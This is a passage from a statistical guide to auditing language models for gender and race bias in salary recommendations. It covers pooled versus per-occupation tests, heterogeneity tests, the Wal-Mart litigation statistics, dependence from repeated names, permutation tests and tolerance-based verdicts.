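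The same rule would prevent most rankings of occupations in a typical pay audit. With standard errors of 1% and τ of 0.5%, two estimated gaps would have to differ by about 2.7 percentage points before an auditor could be 80% confident which true gap was larger.

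## When separate and pooled tests disagree

An auditor can run 28 separate tests and one pooled test on the same salaries and reach opposite conclusions. Separate tests are better at finding a large gap in a few occupations, while a pooled test is better at finding a small gap that most occupations share.

### Three patterns of gaps

Three invented models show the difference. Each audit covers 28 occupations with 160 names per gender, and the results in different occupations are independent. The standard error is 0.11 standard deviations for each occupation's gap and 0.021 for the average gap.

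Suppose a model recommends pay that is 0.1 standard deviations lower for women in every occupation, or about $600 a year in the paralegal example. Separate uncorrected tests would find a significant gap in only about four of the 28 occupations. The pooled test would almost always detect the average gap, because that gap is 4.7 standard errors from zero.

Another model has a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, or $3,600, for paralegals and no gap in the other 27 occupations. A Bonferroni-corrected test detects the paralegal gap 99% of the time. Averaged over all 28 occupations, the gap is 0.6/28 = 0.021 standard deviations. This is one standard error, so the pooled test detects it only 17% of the time.

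The last model favours men by 0.3 standard deviations in 14 occupations and women by 0.3 in the other 14. Separate tests flag about 21 occupations. The average gap is exactly zero, so the pooled test is significant in only 5% of audits, by chance. The pooled test gives the right answer about the average, but higher pay for female surgeons does not help a woman whom the model underpays as a paralegal.

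| True gaps | Occupations flagged, uncorrected | At least one flagged, Bonferroni | Pooled test significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 in all 28 | 4 | 30% | over 99% |
| 0.6 in one | 2.3 | 99% | 17% |
| +0.3 in 14, −0.3 in 14 | 21 | over 99% | 5% |

The uncorrected count is a poor indicator of the paralegals' gap. Although this gap is the largest in the table, the count averages 2.3, compared with 1.4 for a model with no gaps.

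The pooled test is more likely to detect a gap than the corrected tests when more than seven of the 28 occupations have a gap of 0.3 in the same direction. With four such occupations, at least one corrected test is significant 80% of the time and the pooled test 53% of the time. With seven, both figures are about 94%.

An auditor can also test whether all 28 gaps are zero by squaring each occupation's t statistic and adding the squares. Opposite gaps can't cancel out in this sum, as they can in an average. If the model has no gaps, the sum averages 28 and exceeds 41.3 in 5% of audits. This test detects the small gap in every occupation 76% of the time, the paralegals' gap 89% of the time and the opposite gaps almost always. It is a reasonable choice when the auditor doesn't know what pattern to expect, though it doesn't show where the gaps are or whom they favour.

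In *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) used mathematical theory to compare multiple comparisons with analysis of variance, which works much like the sum of squares. Under certain conditions, analysis of variance is close to optimal when the number of real effects is at least about the square root of the number tested. Multiple comparisons are optimal when the number of real effects is below about the fourth root. For 28 occupations, these limits would be roughly five and two, although the theory concerns much larger families. Between the limits, a third method called higher criticism, which looks for an excess of small p-values at many thresholds, can find effects that both other methods miss.

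### Testing whether the gaps differ

The sum of squares splits into two parts. One is the square of the pooled test's statistic, which measures how far the average gap is from zero. The other is Cochran's Q, which measures how much the gaps differ from one another:

Q = (d₁ − d̄)²/s₁² + (d₂ − d̄)²/s₂² + … + (dₘ − d̄)²/sₘ²,

where dⱼ is the estimated gap in occupation j, sⱼ is its standard error, and d̄ is the average gap with precision weights. The null hypothesis is that every occupation has the same true gap, whether or not that gap is zero. If so, Q averages m − 1, which is 27 for 28 occupations, and exceeds 40.1 in 5% of audits. A larger value is evidence of heterogeneity.

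| True gaps | Average Q | Heterogeneity test significant | Pooled test significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in all 28 | 27 | 5% | over 99% |
| 0.6 in one | 55 | 88% | 17% |
| +0.3 in 14, −0.3 in 14 | 229 | over 99% | 5% |

If only the pooled test is significant, the simplest explanation is a similar gap in most occupations. If only Q is significant, the gaps differ across occupations in a way the average doesn't show, and the auditor should look at them individually. Recalculating Q without the most extreme occupation helps to show whether that occupation accounts for the differences. Without the paralegals, Q falls from about 55 to about 26, which is roughly the value expected if the remaining occupations have equal gaps. In the model with opposite gaps, Q stays above 200 whichever occupation the auditor removes.

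The regression version of this test gives each occupation its own gap:

log(salary) = αⱼ + βⱼ × F + e.

The auditor compares this with the pooled regression, which has one β for all occupations, and tests whether the 27 extra coefficients improve the fit by more than chance would. This is a test of the group-by-occupation interaction, and with independent observations it gives nearly the same answer as Q.

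Like any test, it can miss real differences. In the four-occupation audit used earlier, the estimated gaps run from −0.5% for nurses to −6.0% for surgeons. Their precision-weighted average is −2.08%, and

Q = 2.50 + 0.03 + 0.85 + 3.84 = 7.2.

With four occupations, Q must exceed 7.8 to be significant, so this result (p = 0.066) is compatible with a single gap of about 2% in all of them. Adding occupations makes the test more likely to detect variation in the gaps, but with 28 occupations, a standard error of 1% and true gaps that vary by 0.5%, it still does so only 23% of the time.

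The result also depends on the unit of measurement. If a model recommends 2% less for women in every job, a precise audit would find that the gaps differ across jobs in dollars but not in logs. Q can also be significant when every gap is against women, for example when some are 1% and others 5%, so the auditor has to check the signs and confidence intervals to see whether the gaps change direction.

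### Evidence from published audits

Published audits contain several of these patterns. For example, the four significant gender gaps found for GPT-3.5 in the 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues did not all favor the same gender. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* allows a more direct comparison because its appendix gives separate and pooled p-values from the same data.

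The researchers took eight photographs for each of six occupations and edited each into ten versions, changing only the race and gender of the face. They paired every image with 50 short biographies, which produced 24,000 combinations, and asked three models, all since superseded, to recommend a salary. Each race test compares four groups with White candidates at once.

| Model | Cue | Occupations with p < 0.05 | Pooled p-value |
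|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | Race | All six | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Gender | Cook | 0.133 |
| GPT-5 | Race | Doctor | 0.055 |
| GPT-5 | Gender | None | 0.349 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Race | Cook, nurse, teacher | 0.470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gender | Cook, lawyer | 0.082 |

The separate and pooled tests agree on race for Llama. Its gender results look more like those of the model that underpaid only paralegals. The p-value for cooks is 0.001, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests, but the pooled test finds no significant gap. GPT-5's only significant result, a p-value of 0.039 for doctors, does not remain significant after correction.

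The separate and pooled tests disagree most for Gemini. Its race p-values are 0.020 for teachers, 0.008 for nurses and below 0.001 for cooks, but the pooled p-value is 0.470, which on its own gives no sign of racial bias. Fisher's method combines independent p-values into one test of whether all the gaps are zero. It gives a p-value below 0.001 for race and about 0.002 for gender, so Gemini very probably treated some of these groups differently in at least one occupation.

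The researchers suggest that the pooled tests missed this because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out and a few extreme salaries made the average too noisy. Their charts show race gaps that shrink or reverse from one occupation to another, but the p-values can't show how much each explanation contributes. If the regression used dollars, erratic recommendations for chief executives could have hidden gaps in the other five occupations even if those gaps all ran in the same direction. Repeating the pooled test on log salaries would show how much the extreme values matter, and testing the race-by-occupation interaction would show whether the gaps differ between occupations. The appendix tests an interaction between race and gender, but this only checks whether the race gap differs between men and women.

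A large pay gap in one occupation that shrinks when the auditor pools occupations is weaker evidence than it seems that bias varies by occupation. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Mistral's gap was 11 cents in consulting but under 3 cents across all fields. The researchers singled out the 11-cent gap as the largest from about 1,250 comparisons between men and women, covering seven models, 24 fields, several prompts and two sets of names, so it may not mean that consulting is especially biased.

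Each field had only five résumés, so the consulting figure is based on about 125 replies per gender. If recommendations for the same résumé have a standard deviation of 20%, the gap between genders has a standard error of about 2.5%. Among 1,250 such gaps, the largest would then show women about 8% behind men even if no model had any bias. The fall from 11 cents to 3 is therefore partly due to selecting the most extreme result, in addition to any real difference between fields.

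For pay, the researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which responds to any difference between two distributions, so the paper's results don't separate a difference in average pay from a difference in spread. The test can be significant when men and women have the same average salary but women's salaries are more spread out.

The paper has better evidence that gaps differ between models. Five of the seven models recommended lower pay for women on average, while GPT-4 and Gemini did not. Pooling results across models can therefore hide gaps in the same way as pooling across occupations.

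### Dukes v. Wal-Mart

Courts spent more than a decade on a similar disagreement about real employees' pay. In 2001, women sued Wal-Mart for discrimination in pay and promotion, and they asked to represent about 1.5 million current and former employees in a class action. They first had to show that all these women's claims raised a common question. Each side hired an expert to analyse the company's payroll.

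The U.S. District Court's *Dukes v. Wal-Mart* (2004) describes two analyses of Wal-Mart's pay. The workers' statistician, Richard Drogin, ran a regression for each of the company's 41 regions and found that women earned significantly less than similar men in every one, by 5% to 15% a year. Wal-Mart's economist, Joan Haworth, argued that the analysis should follow the decisions of store managers, because they set hourly pay. She divided stores into smaller units, such as the grocery department, and ran about 7,500 regressions. These showed gaps in a limited number of cases but no broad pattern.

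Drogin found a significant pay gap in all 41 regions, which could not plausibly be due to chance and showed that the gap was not confined to one part of the country. This does not establish that most stores had a gap, because each region had 80 to 85 stores, and the regional average could be significant if a fifth of them underpaid women heavily and the rest paid men and women equally.

Haworth's results had the opposite weakness. Chance alone would make about 375 of 7,500 tests significant at the 5% level, roughly half of them against women, so a few scattered gaps prove little. The absence of a broad pattern is also weak evidence of equal pay, because tests on small units have low power. Suppose every unit had 50 men and 50 women, similar workers' wages had a standard deviation of $1 an hour, and every unit paid women 9 cents an hour less. Each test would then have about a 7% chance of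 detecting the gap, so only about 550 of the 7,500 would be significant.

Labor Economists and Statisticians (2011), a group that filed a brief supporting the workers, made the same point with coins. If ten people each toss a coin three times and all get three heads, no single result is surprising, since each has a one in eight chance. But the chance that all thirty tosses land heads is below one in a billion.

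According to the brief, Haworth's own company-wide analysis found that women in hourly jobs earned 9 cents an hour less than men in 2001, while Drogin's found a gap of 37 cents. Both gaps were statistically significant. They differed in size because the two experts used different models. Haworth controlled for factors such as starting pay and recent promotions, which discrimination may itself have affected. The gap she found was largely hidden only when she divided the workforce into thousands of units.

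Wal-Mart also objected that Drogin had not run a Chow test, which checks whether the same regression fits different groups of data. This was the wrong test of heterogeneity because, as Labor Economists and Statisticians explained, Haworth's version tested whether any of the coefficients differed between units, including those for factors other than sex. In a pay audit, such a test would be significant simply because surgeons earn more than nurses. Finding out whether the gap differs requires testing the interaction terms alone.

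Another objection was Simpson's paradox, in which a pooled comparison shows a gap that does not exist within any unit. This can happen if women work mostly in stores that pay everyone less. The Ninth Circuit rejected the objection in *Dukes v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2010) because Wal-Mart had not shown that a paradox was likely. Drogin had also controlled for each person's store, just as occupation intercepts control for occupation in a pay audit.

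The trial court accepted the regional analysis in 2004, partly because Wal-Mart's stores shared policies and a strong corporate culture. The Ninth Circuit largely upheld that decision and called Haworth's groups "too small to yield any meaningful results". The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in 2011. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Class Certification* (2013), one of the Supreme Court's objections was that an isolated problem might have skewed the regional figures. This objection is statistically sound, because a regional average can be the same whether a few stores are very unequal or all of them have a small gap.

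The workers then proposed a smaller class in three regions with 250 stores, and presented results for smaller units. For promotions to management trainee, 19 of 42 districts showed a significant disparity. For hourly pay, the workers conceded that at least 74% of stores showed no significant gap in any given year. The judge refused to certify the class, noting that the workers had found no region where most of the relevant units showed significant disparities across the decisions they challenged.

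Requiring significant results in a majority of units is a poor way to decide whether disparities exist or how common they are. Nineteen of the 42 districts had significant results, which is less than a majority, but chance alone would produce only about two. The pay figure is even harder to interpret. If 26% of stores had a significant gap, every store might have had the same modest gap, about 1.3 times its standard error, or 22% might have had gaps too large for the test to miss and the rest none. Only the first case would suggest a problem common to all stores.

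The workers also submitted a sign test, arguing that many insignificant gaps in the same direction can form a pattern. The judge agreed that this was some evidence but did not think it was enough. The legal standard also required the workers to offer a common explanation for why women fared worse, which neither a pooled test nor a count of stores can provide.

An estimate of how much the gap varied between stores would have answered the Supreme Court's statistical objection more directly than any of these counts. This variation is much easier to measure with many stores, even if each store's gap is imprecisely estimated. If the standard deviation of the true gaps is half the standard error of each estimate, Cochran's Q test detects the variation 23% of the time with 28 units, about 80% with 250, and almost always with Wal-Mart's 3,400 stores.

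## What counts as an independent observation

Most of the calculations so far have assumed independent observations, meaning that knowing the random error in one recommended salary doesn't help predict the error in another. Real audits often break this assumption. If a model happens to recommend high pay for Heather, it may do so in every prompt that contains her name, so twenty replies about Heather carry less information than one reply about each of twenty women. An auditor who counts the replies about Heather as twenty independent observations gets too small a standard error, which all four approaches rely on.

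### Sources of variation

Recommended salaries in one occupation vary mainly because of the randomness of each reply and differences in the name, the biography and the wording of the prompt. Collecting more replies, names, biographies or wordings does not make up for having too few of any of the others.

Repeating a prompt reduces only the first kind of variation, and there is little of it at temperature 0. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to score Japanese résumés at temperature 0. When software removed the candidates' names, the prompts for men and women became identical, and the paired scores matched 83% of the time.

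Names matter most, because the auditor assigns gender to names and not to replies. Every reply about Heather is a reply about a woman, so the gender gap is a difference between two sets of names. With n names per group and r replies per name, its standard error is

SE = √(2 × (σ_N² + σ_R²/r)/n),

where σ_N is the standard deviation between names of the same gender and σ_R is the standard deviation between replies about one name. More replies shrink only the second term. The table uses σ_N = $2,000 and σ_R = $5,600, which together give a spread of about $6,000, as in the paralegal example.

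| Names per group | Replies per name | Replies per group | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 | 160 | $665 |
| 160 | 10 | 1,600 | $299 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | $944 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | $1,420 |

The last audit has the most replies but the least precise result. If the auditor treated its 4,000 replies per group as independent, the standard error would appear to be $133. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI peer review, similarly collected 400,000 responses, with 50 trials of each combination, but used only four names for each combination of race and gender.

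Biographies are less of a problem, because the auditor can give the same biography to men and women. A strong biography then raises both averages equally and does not change the gap. A test that ignores this matching can even be too cautious. Geiger and colleagues sent each of 7,600 prompts to each model 13 times and treated the replies as independent. Every combination of university and degree subject appeared equally often with each pronoun, so differences between universities could not create a pronoun gap, but they added noise to the tests. The tests were probably too cautious in this respect, unless the pronoun's effect varied widely between universities.

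The wording of the prompt can change the gap as well as the salary. In the same audit, GPT-4o favoured "she" when the employer asked, but recommended $809 more for "he" when the new hire asked for advice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a similar result from Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage and found that asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects comparable to those of the demographic cues. An audit with one wording therefore measures the gap only for that wording, even if it uses many names.

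### The design effect

Suppose an auditor collects k replies about each name in one occupation. Each reply has variance σ², and any two replies about the same name have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the name's average:

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If the replies were independent, the variance would be σ²/k. The usual formula therefore understates the variance by the factor in brackets, which is called the design effect.

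With 20 biographies per name and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the true standard error is √2.9, or about 1.7, times the reported one. A gap reported as 1.96 standard errors from zero is actually 1.15 from zero. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large 25% of the time, so that is the false-positive rate of the nominal 5% test.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. The table shows the error rates for 28 occupations with no true gaps, assuming a name's effect in one occupation is unrelated to its effect in the others.

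| Analysis | Intended error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One uncorrected test | 5% | 25% |
| At least one of 28 Bonferroni tests | 5% | 85% |
| Pooled test | 5% | 25% |
| Cochran's Q test for heterogeneity | 5% | 98% |

Joint estimation also overstates how much the true gaps vary, because the auditor subtracts too little noise. If every occupation has the same gap and the true standard error is 1%, the reported one will be 0.59%, and the formula for τ will give about 0.8% instead of zero.

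When an audit repeats a few names thousands of times, even a tiny correlation between replies for the same name can greatly reduce the t statistic. The smallest gap that Born and colleagues found in their second study was 0.14 standard deviations, which is 9.9 standard errors from zero if all 20,000 replies per model are independent. If an audit of that size used ten names per gender, with 1,000 replies each, a within-name correlation of 0.01 would reduce the t statistic from 9.9 to 3.0, and one of 0.05 would reduce it to 1.4. Partly for this reason, Born and colleagues used several names per gender and also analysed their results by name.

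### Grouping by biography but not by name

Nghiem and colleagues used the right unit in their first salary experiment, because each name contributed a single average to the t-test. Their second experiment used 20 biographies per occupation, and the regression had a baseline for each biography but no term for names. Any effect specific to the name Heather was therefore left in the residual variation, which the regression treated as independent across the 20 replies for that name.

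The real within-name correlation is unknown, so no one can say how much this affected the results. With 20 biographies, the false-positive rate would be as follows.

| Within-name correlation | Design effect | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 45% |

At a correlation of 0.1, chance would produce about 49 significant results among the 196 comparisons with White men for each model, instead of the 10 expected if the observations were independent. Both models had more than 100, so the audit probably detected real differences. Individual results are much less reliable, since a reported p-value of 0.001 would become 0.053.

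The regression also assumed that the gap was the same for every biography. If the gap varied across biographies with a standard deviation of one percentage point, using only 20 of them would add about 0.22 points to the standard error for an auditor who wants to generalise to other biographies, and some of the significant gaps were no larger than 0.22 points.

Hoffstedde and colleagues came closer to a full solution. They matched 12 male names with 12 female names of similar popularity, and their regression included baselines for the résumé, the model and the name pair. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. A baseline shared by both names in a pair cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so it accounts for a pair that scores high overall but not for one female name that scores unusually high. Accounting for individual names requires a separate baseline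 for every name or a separate gap for every pair.

### Occupations that share the same names

Even if each occupation's test is valid, using the same names in every occupation makes the results correlated. If the female names in an audit happen to include several that the model associates with low pay, the estimated gap will be too large in many occupations at once.

This leaves the expected number of false positives at 1.4 for 28 occupations with no true gaps, but it changes how much the number varies. Let V be the number of false positives among m tests at threshold α, and let r be the average correlation between the outcomes of two tests, where an outcome is 1 if the test is significant and 0 if not. Then

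Var(V) = mα(1 − α) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The bracket is another design effect, with occupations in place of replies. The outcomes are less strongly correlated than the estimated gaps. If the estimated gaps in two occupations have a correlation of 0.5, r is only about 0.14, but with 28 occupations this still multiplies the variance by almost five.

| Correlation between estimated gaps | Expected false positives | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one | Chance of six or more |
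|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 64% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 49% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 25% | 8% |

Using the same names across occupations makes an audit more likely to have no false positives, but also much more likely to have many. Six significant results would be strong evidence of bias if the tests were independent, but when the tests share names, one unlucky set of names can easily produce that many.

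Statisticians know this problem well from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes on the same few people. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, shows that dependence between tests greatly affects the variance of the count, so the formula for independent tests is inadequate. His formula uses the correlation between every pair of tests, and he suggests sampling the pairs when there are too many to calculate. With 28 occupations there are only 378 pairs. Efron (2007), in *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing*, addresses the same problem.

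Shared names distort the pooled test most, because it averages over all the occupations in which they appear. If the gaps in different occupations have a correlation of 0.5, pooling 28 occupations reduces the standard error by a factor of 1.4 instead of the 5.3 that independent gaps would give. A regression that treats all 8,960 salaries as independent would then report a significant average gap in 61% of audits of an unbiased model. If every name appears in every occupation, the auditor can correct this by averaging each name's log salary over the 28 occupations and running a t-test on the 320 averages.

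### Clustered standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors extend this remedy to regressions and incomplete data. The usual formula squares each observation's error and adds up the squares. The clustered formula adds up each name's errors before squaring the total, so errors in the same direction count for more. It needs a reasonably large number of clusters, so it works well with 160 names per group, but with four it usually gives a standard error that is too small.

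In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report clustered and unclustered results side by side. They tested 14 models on 6,006 real job adverts. For each advert, they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

Their unclustered analysis was McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two applicants got different answers:

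χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c),

where b is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant succeeded and c the number in which only the Black applicant did. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. This gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points and a χ² of about 186, where 3.84 would be significant. All the later models showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black applicants.

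For the clustered analysis, Gao and colleagues used a bootstrap that resampled whole adverts, so each advert's four pairs stayed together. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5 was 1.82 to 2.43 points, and treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places. Clustering made more difference to the result for Gemma 4 31B's small gender gap, where each advert supplied eight pairs. It raised the p-value from 0.009, calculated from the published counts, to 0.023. That corresponds to a design effect of about 1.35 and a correlation of about 0.05 between pairs from the same advert.

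Clustering by advert makes little difference because an attractive job raises both applicants' chances, so its effect mostly cancels out within the pair. Clustering this way also doesn't address the main problem, which is that the researchers drew names from fixed lists, so each name recurs across many adverts. If each first name appeared in 800 pairs, a correlation of only 0.005 between pairs that share a name would make the variance at least five times larger. The GPT-3.5 result would still be significant, but the smallest significant race gaps, at about 0.4 points, would no longer be.

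### Random effects and permutation

An auditor can also add names to the mixed model:

salary = μ + β × F + b + v + e,

where b is the effect of the biography, as before, and v is the effect of the name. The standard deviation of v shows how much names of the same gender differ, which is useful for planning the next audit. The method assumes that name effects follow a normal distribution, and it can struggle when there are few names. Hoffstedde and colleagues got warnings that their software had estimated some of these variances at or near zero, which they took as a sign that the model might be too complex for the data.

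A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. If gender has no effect on the model, the labels "male" and "female" are arbitrary, and the auditor can see what chance produces by reassigning them:

1. Shuffle the gender labels among the 320 names, within each racial group if the names also signal race.
2. Keep all of a name's salaries together, so that Heather has the same new label in every occupation and biography.
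3. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels and record the number of significant occupations.
4. Do this 10,000 times and find how often the shuffled count is at least as large as the real one.

Because each name's salaries stay together, the shuffled data have the same dependence as the real data, and the auditor does not have to estimate a correlation. Shuffling individual replies would destroy this dependence and bring back the original error.

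The same shuffles can replace the Bonferroni correction. For each shuffle, the auditor records the largest absolute t statistic among the 28 occupations. The auditor then flags an occupation only if its absolute t statistic in the real data exceeds 95% of these recorded values. This threshold limits the family-wise error rate to about 5% when no occupation has a gap, and the threshold is lower than Bonferroni's when the occupations' results are closely related.

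A permutation test also shows when an audit has too few names. Four female and four male names can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. No result could remain significant after correction for even two tests, however many replies the auditor collected. With 12 matched pairs, swapping the labels within pairs gives 4,096 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.0005.

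### Rounded salaries

Models often recommend round figures, such as $65,000 or $70,000, which makes medians a poor measure of the gap. When the new hire asked GPT-4o for advice, Geiger and colleagues found that the median for "he" was $5,000 higher than for "she", but the means differed by only $809. When the employer asked, the medians were equal but the mean was higher for "she". Nghiem and colleagues compared mean salaries by gender because the medians were almost identical.

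Rounding to steps of $5,000 has little effect on a t-test if the salaries still spread over several values. The test becomes unreliable when nearly every name gets the same salary. Suppose a model recommends $70,000 for all 160 male names and for 156 of the 160 female names, and $65,000 for the other four. The gap is $125, and Welch's t-test gives a p-value of 0.045. But if the four low salaries were assigned to names at random, all four would go to the same gender about 12% of the time. A permutation test gives the correct p-value, 0.12, because it counts the possible arrangements instead of assuming that the averages follow a bell curve.

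Rank tests limit the influence of extreme salaries. They put all the salaries in order and compare the groups' average positions, so one absurd recommendation of $5 million counts no more than any other highest salary. Geiger and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test to compare several groups at once, then Dunn's test to compare the pronouns in pairs. Tied salaries share the same rank, and when almost all are tied, the usual large-sample formula for the p-value has the same weakness as the t-test. In the example with four low salaries, it also gives a p-value of about 0.045. Rank tests also assume independent observations, so an auditor who has 20 replies about each name should average them before ranking the names.

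## How large a gap matters, and which errors cost more

A reply from a language model costs a fraction of a cent, so an auditor can collect enough replies to find a statistically significant gap in almost any occupation where the true gap isn't exactly zero, even if that gap is too small to matter. Before counting the occupations with significant gaps, the auditor has to decide how large a gap matters and whether a false alarm or a missed gap is worse.

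### How the count grows with the sample

With n names per group and one reply per name, the standard error of a gap is √(2/n) standard deviations. A true gap of d standard deviations therefore gives a t statistic that averages

d/√(2/n) = d√(n/2).

Quadrupling the number of names doubles the t statistic, so any gap above zero becomes significant with enough names. The table shows a hypothetical model that recommends $300 less for women in all 28 occupations. In the paralegal example, $300 is 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.4% of salary.

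| Names per group | Standard error | Occupations significant, uncorrected | Occupations significant, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | $671 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | $268 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 | $120 | 20 | 7 |
| 20,000 | $60 | 28 | 27 |

The model is the same in every row, so headlines of "2 of 28 occupations" and "28 of 28" would describe identical behaviour. Correcting for multiple tests only delays the increase in the number of significant results.

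Very small gaps are also cheap to detect. Geiger and colleagues paid $107.60 for their 395,200 queries in 2024. At that rate, about $42 buys enough replies for an even chance that a gap of $60 a year in one occupation will be statistically significant, if the replies are independent.

The extra replies need to be about new names. If an audit collected 10,000 replies per gender about the same 160 names and the test treated those replies as independent, about 14 of the 28 occupations would be significant even for an unbiased model. This estimate uses the variation between names and replies assumed in the previous section.

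The pronoun audit by Geiger and colleagues shows that statistically significant differences can be small. Thirty of their 48 comparisons remained significant after a very strict correction, but the average difference was $1,060, or about 1% of salary. Of the 30 significant differences, 28 were below $2,500. The largest was $3,936, between new hires who told GPT-3.5 that their pronouns were they/them and those who mentioned no pronouns.

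Other details in the prompt mattered more, as did the choice of model. Mentioning a Harvard degree added $7,100 on average compared with naming no university. When the new hire asked for advice, GPT-4o recommended $30,426 more than the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5.

A 1% gap can still do harm. If men and women later get the same percentage raises, a woman who starts 1% behind stays 1% behind. A popular model may also advise millions of people. We can't tell from a p-value whether 1% is too much.

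### Setting a tolerance first

A tolerance is the largest gap the auditor will treat as negligible, and the auditor sets it before seeing the data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, a 2026 paper on what companies charge different groups, gives the main reason for using one, which is that a test against zero flags trivial differences in large datasets and misses serious ones in small datasets.

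No finite audit can show that a gap is exactly zero, so every audit has some tolerance. An auditor with 160 names per group who tests against zero will usually miss gaps below $1,320, and the sample size, rather than anyone's judgment, sets that tolerance. Some may object that women should not receive even $1 less because they are women. Geiger and colleagues describe this way of thinking about protected groups, under which any significant gender gap counts as discrimination. A regulator who wants to be this strict can set a very small tolerance and require enough data to enforce it.

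A percentage works better than a dollar amount when salaries vary widely, since $700 is 1% of a paralegal's pay but less than 0.2% of a surgeon's. The pricing paper limits both the ratio between groups and the difference in dollars, and companies must meet both limits. Tang and colleagues' paper on empirical likelihood also allows the limits to differ by direction, so an auditor who considers gaps against women more harmful than gaps against men could set a stricter limit for gaps against women.

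### Three verdicts for one occupation

Let d be the estimated gap, s its standard error and Δ the tolerance. To show that the gap exceeds the tolerance in the direction of the estimate, the auditor tests the null hypothesis that it is Δ or less, using

(|d| − Δ)/s.

A value above 1.645 is significant at 5% in a one-sided test. To show that the gap lies within the tolerance, the auditor reverses the null hypothesis and assumes that the gap is at least Δ in one direction or the other. The equivalence test rejects both possibilities if

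(Δ − |d|)/s

is above 1.645. Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests".

The 90% confidence interval, which is d plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, combines both tests. The verdict is "above" if the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance on one side, "within" if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance, and undecided otherwise. The "above" and "within" verdicts are each wrong at most about 5% of the time if the tolerance is at least as large as the standard error. In *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend this kind of procedure for researchers who want to know whether an effect is meaningfully negative, meaningfully positive or practically zero.

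The table applies the rule to paralegals, with a tolerance of $700, or about 1% of salary. The top row is the audit from the first section, and the others are variations on it.

| Names per group | Estimated gap | p-value against zero | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | $1,500 | 0.026 | $393 to $2,607 | Undecided |
| 160 | $300 | 0.66 | −$807 to $1,407 | Undecided |
| 1,600 | $1,500 | below 0.001 | $1,151 to $1,849 | Above |
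| 1,600 | $300 | 0.16 | −$49 to $649 | Within |
| 10,000 | $300 | below 0.001 | $160 to $440 | Within |

The original gap of $1,500 differs significantly from zero but does not significantly exceed the $700 tolerance. The test statistic is (1,500 − 700)/671 = 1.19, with a p-value of 0.12. The gap in the last row is highly significant but negligible by the auditor's own standard.

*Beyond “non-significant” results* distinguishes between a negligible difference and too little data. The two $300 gaps with p-values above 0.05 illustrate this distinction, because the auditor can rule out a gap above $700 with 1,600 names but not with 160.

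An auditor with 160 names per group could never reach a verdict of "within" at this tolerance, because the interval extends $1,107 on each side of the estimate. The auditor would need about 400 names per group even if the observed gap were exactly zero, and about 1,260 to have an 80% chance of reaching that verdict when the true gap is zero.

Certifying a whole model is harder still, because all 28 occupations have to pass the test for being within the tolerance. No correction for multiple tests is needed. For a model to be wrongly certified, an occupation with an excessive gap must pass its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If every true gap is zero and the results are independent, an 80% chance of passing all 28 tests requires about 2,700 names per group.

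Publishing the intervals also lets readers apply their own tolerance. In the fourth row, the verdict would be "within" for any tolerance above $649, so a reader who prefers $500 can see that the result is inconclusive at that tolerance.

### A null result and its detection floor

An auditor who finds no gaps has to show that the audit could have found them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this more thoroughly than most in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They started from a benchmark on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking applications side by side. They tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

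The study used 12 applications in each of three fields and presented each one under 40 names. The models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants. Four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with White applicants, and women with men) in each field and format gave 36 planned tests. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

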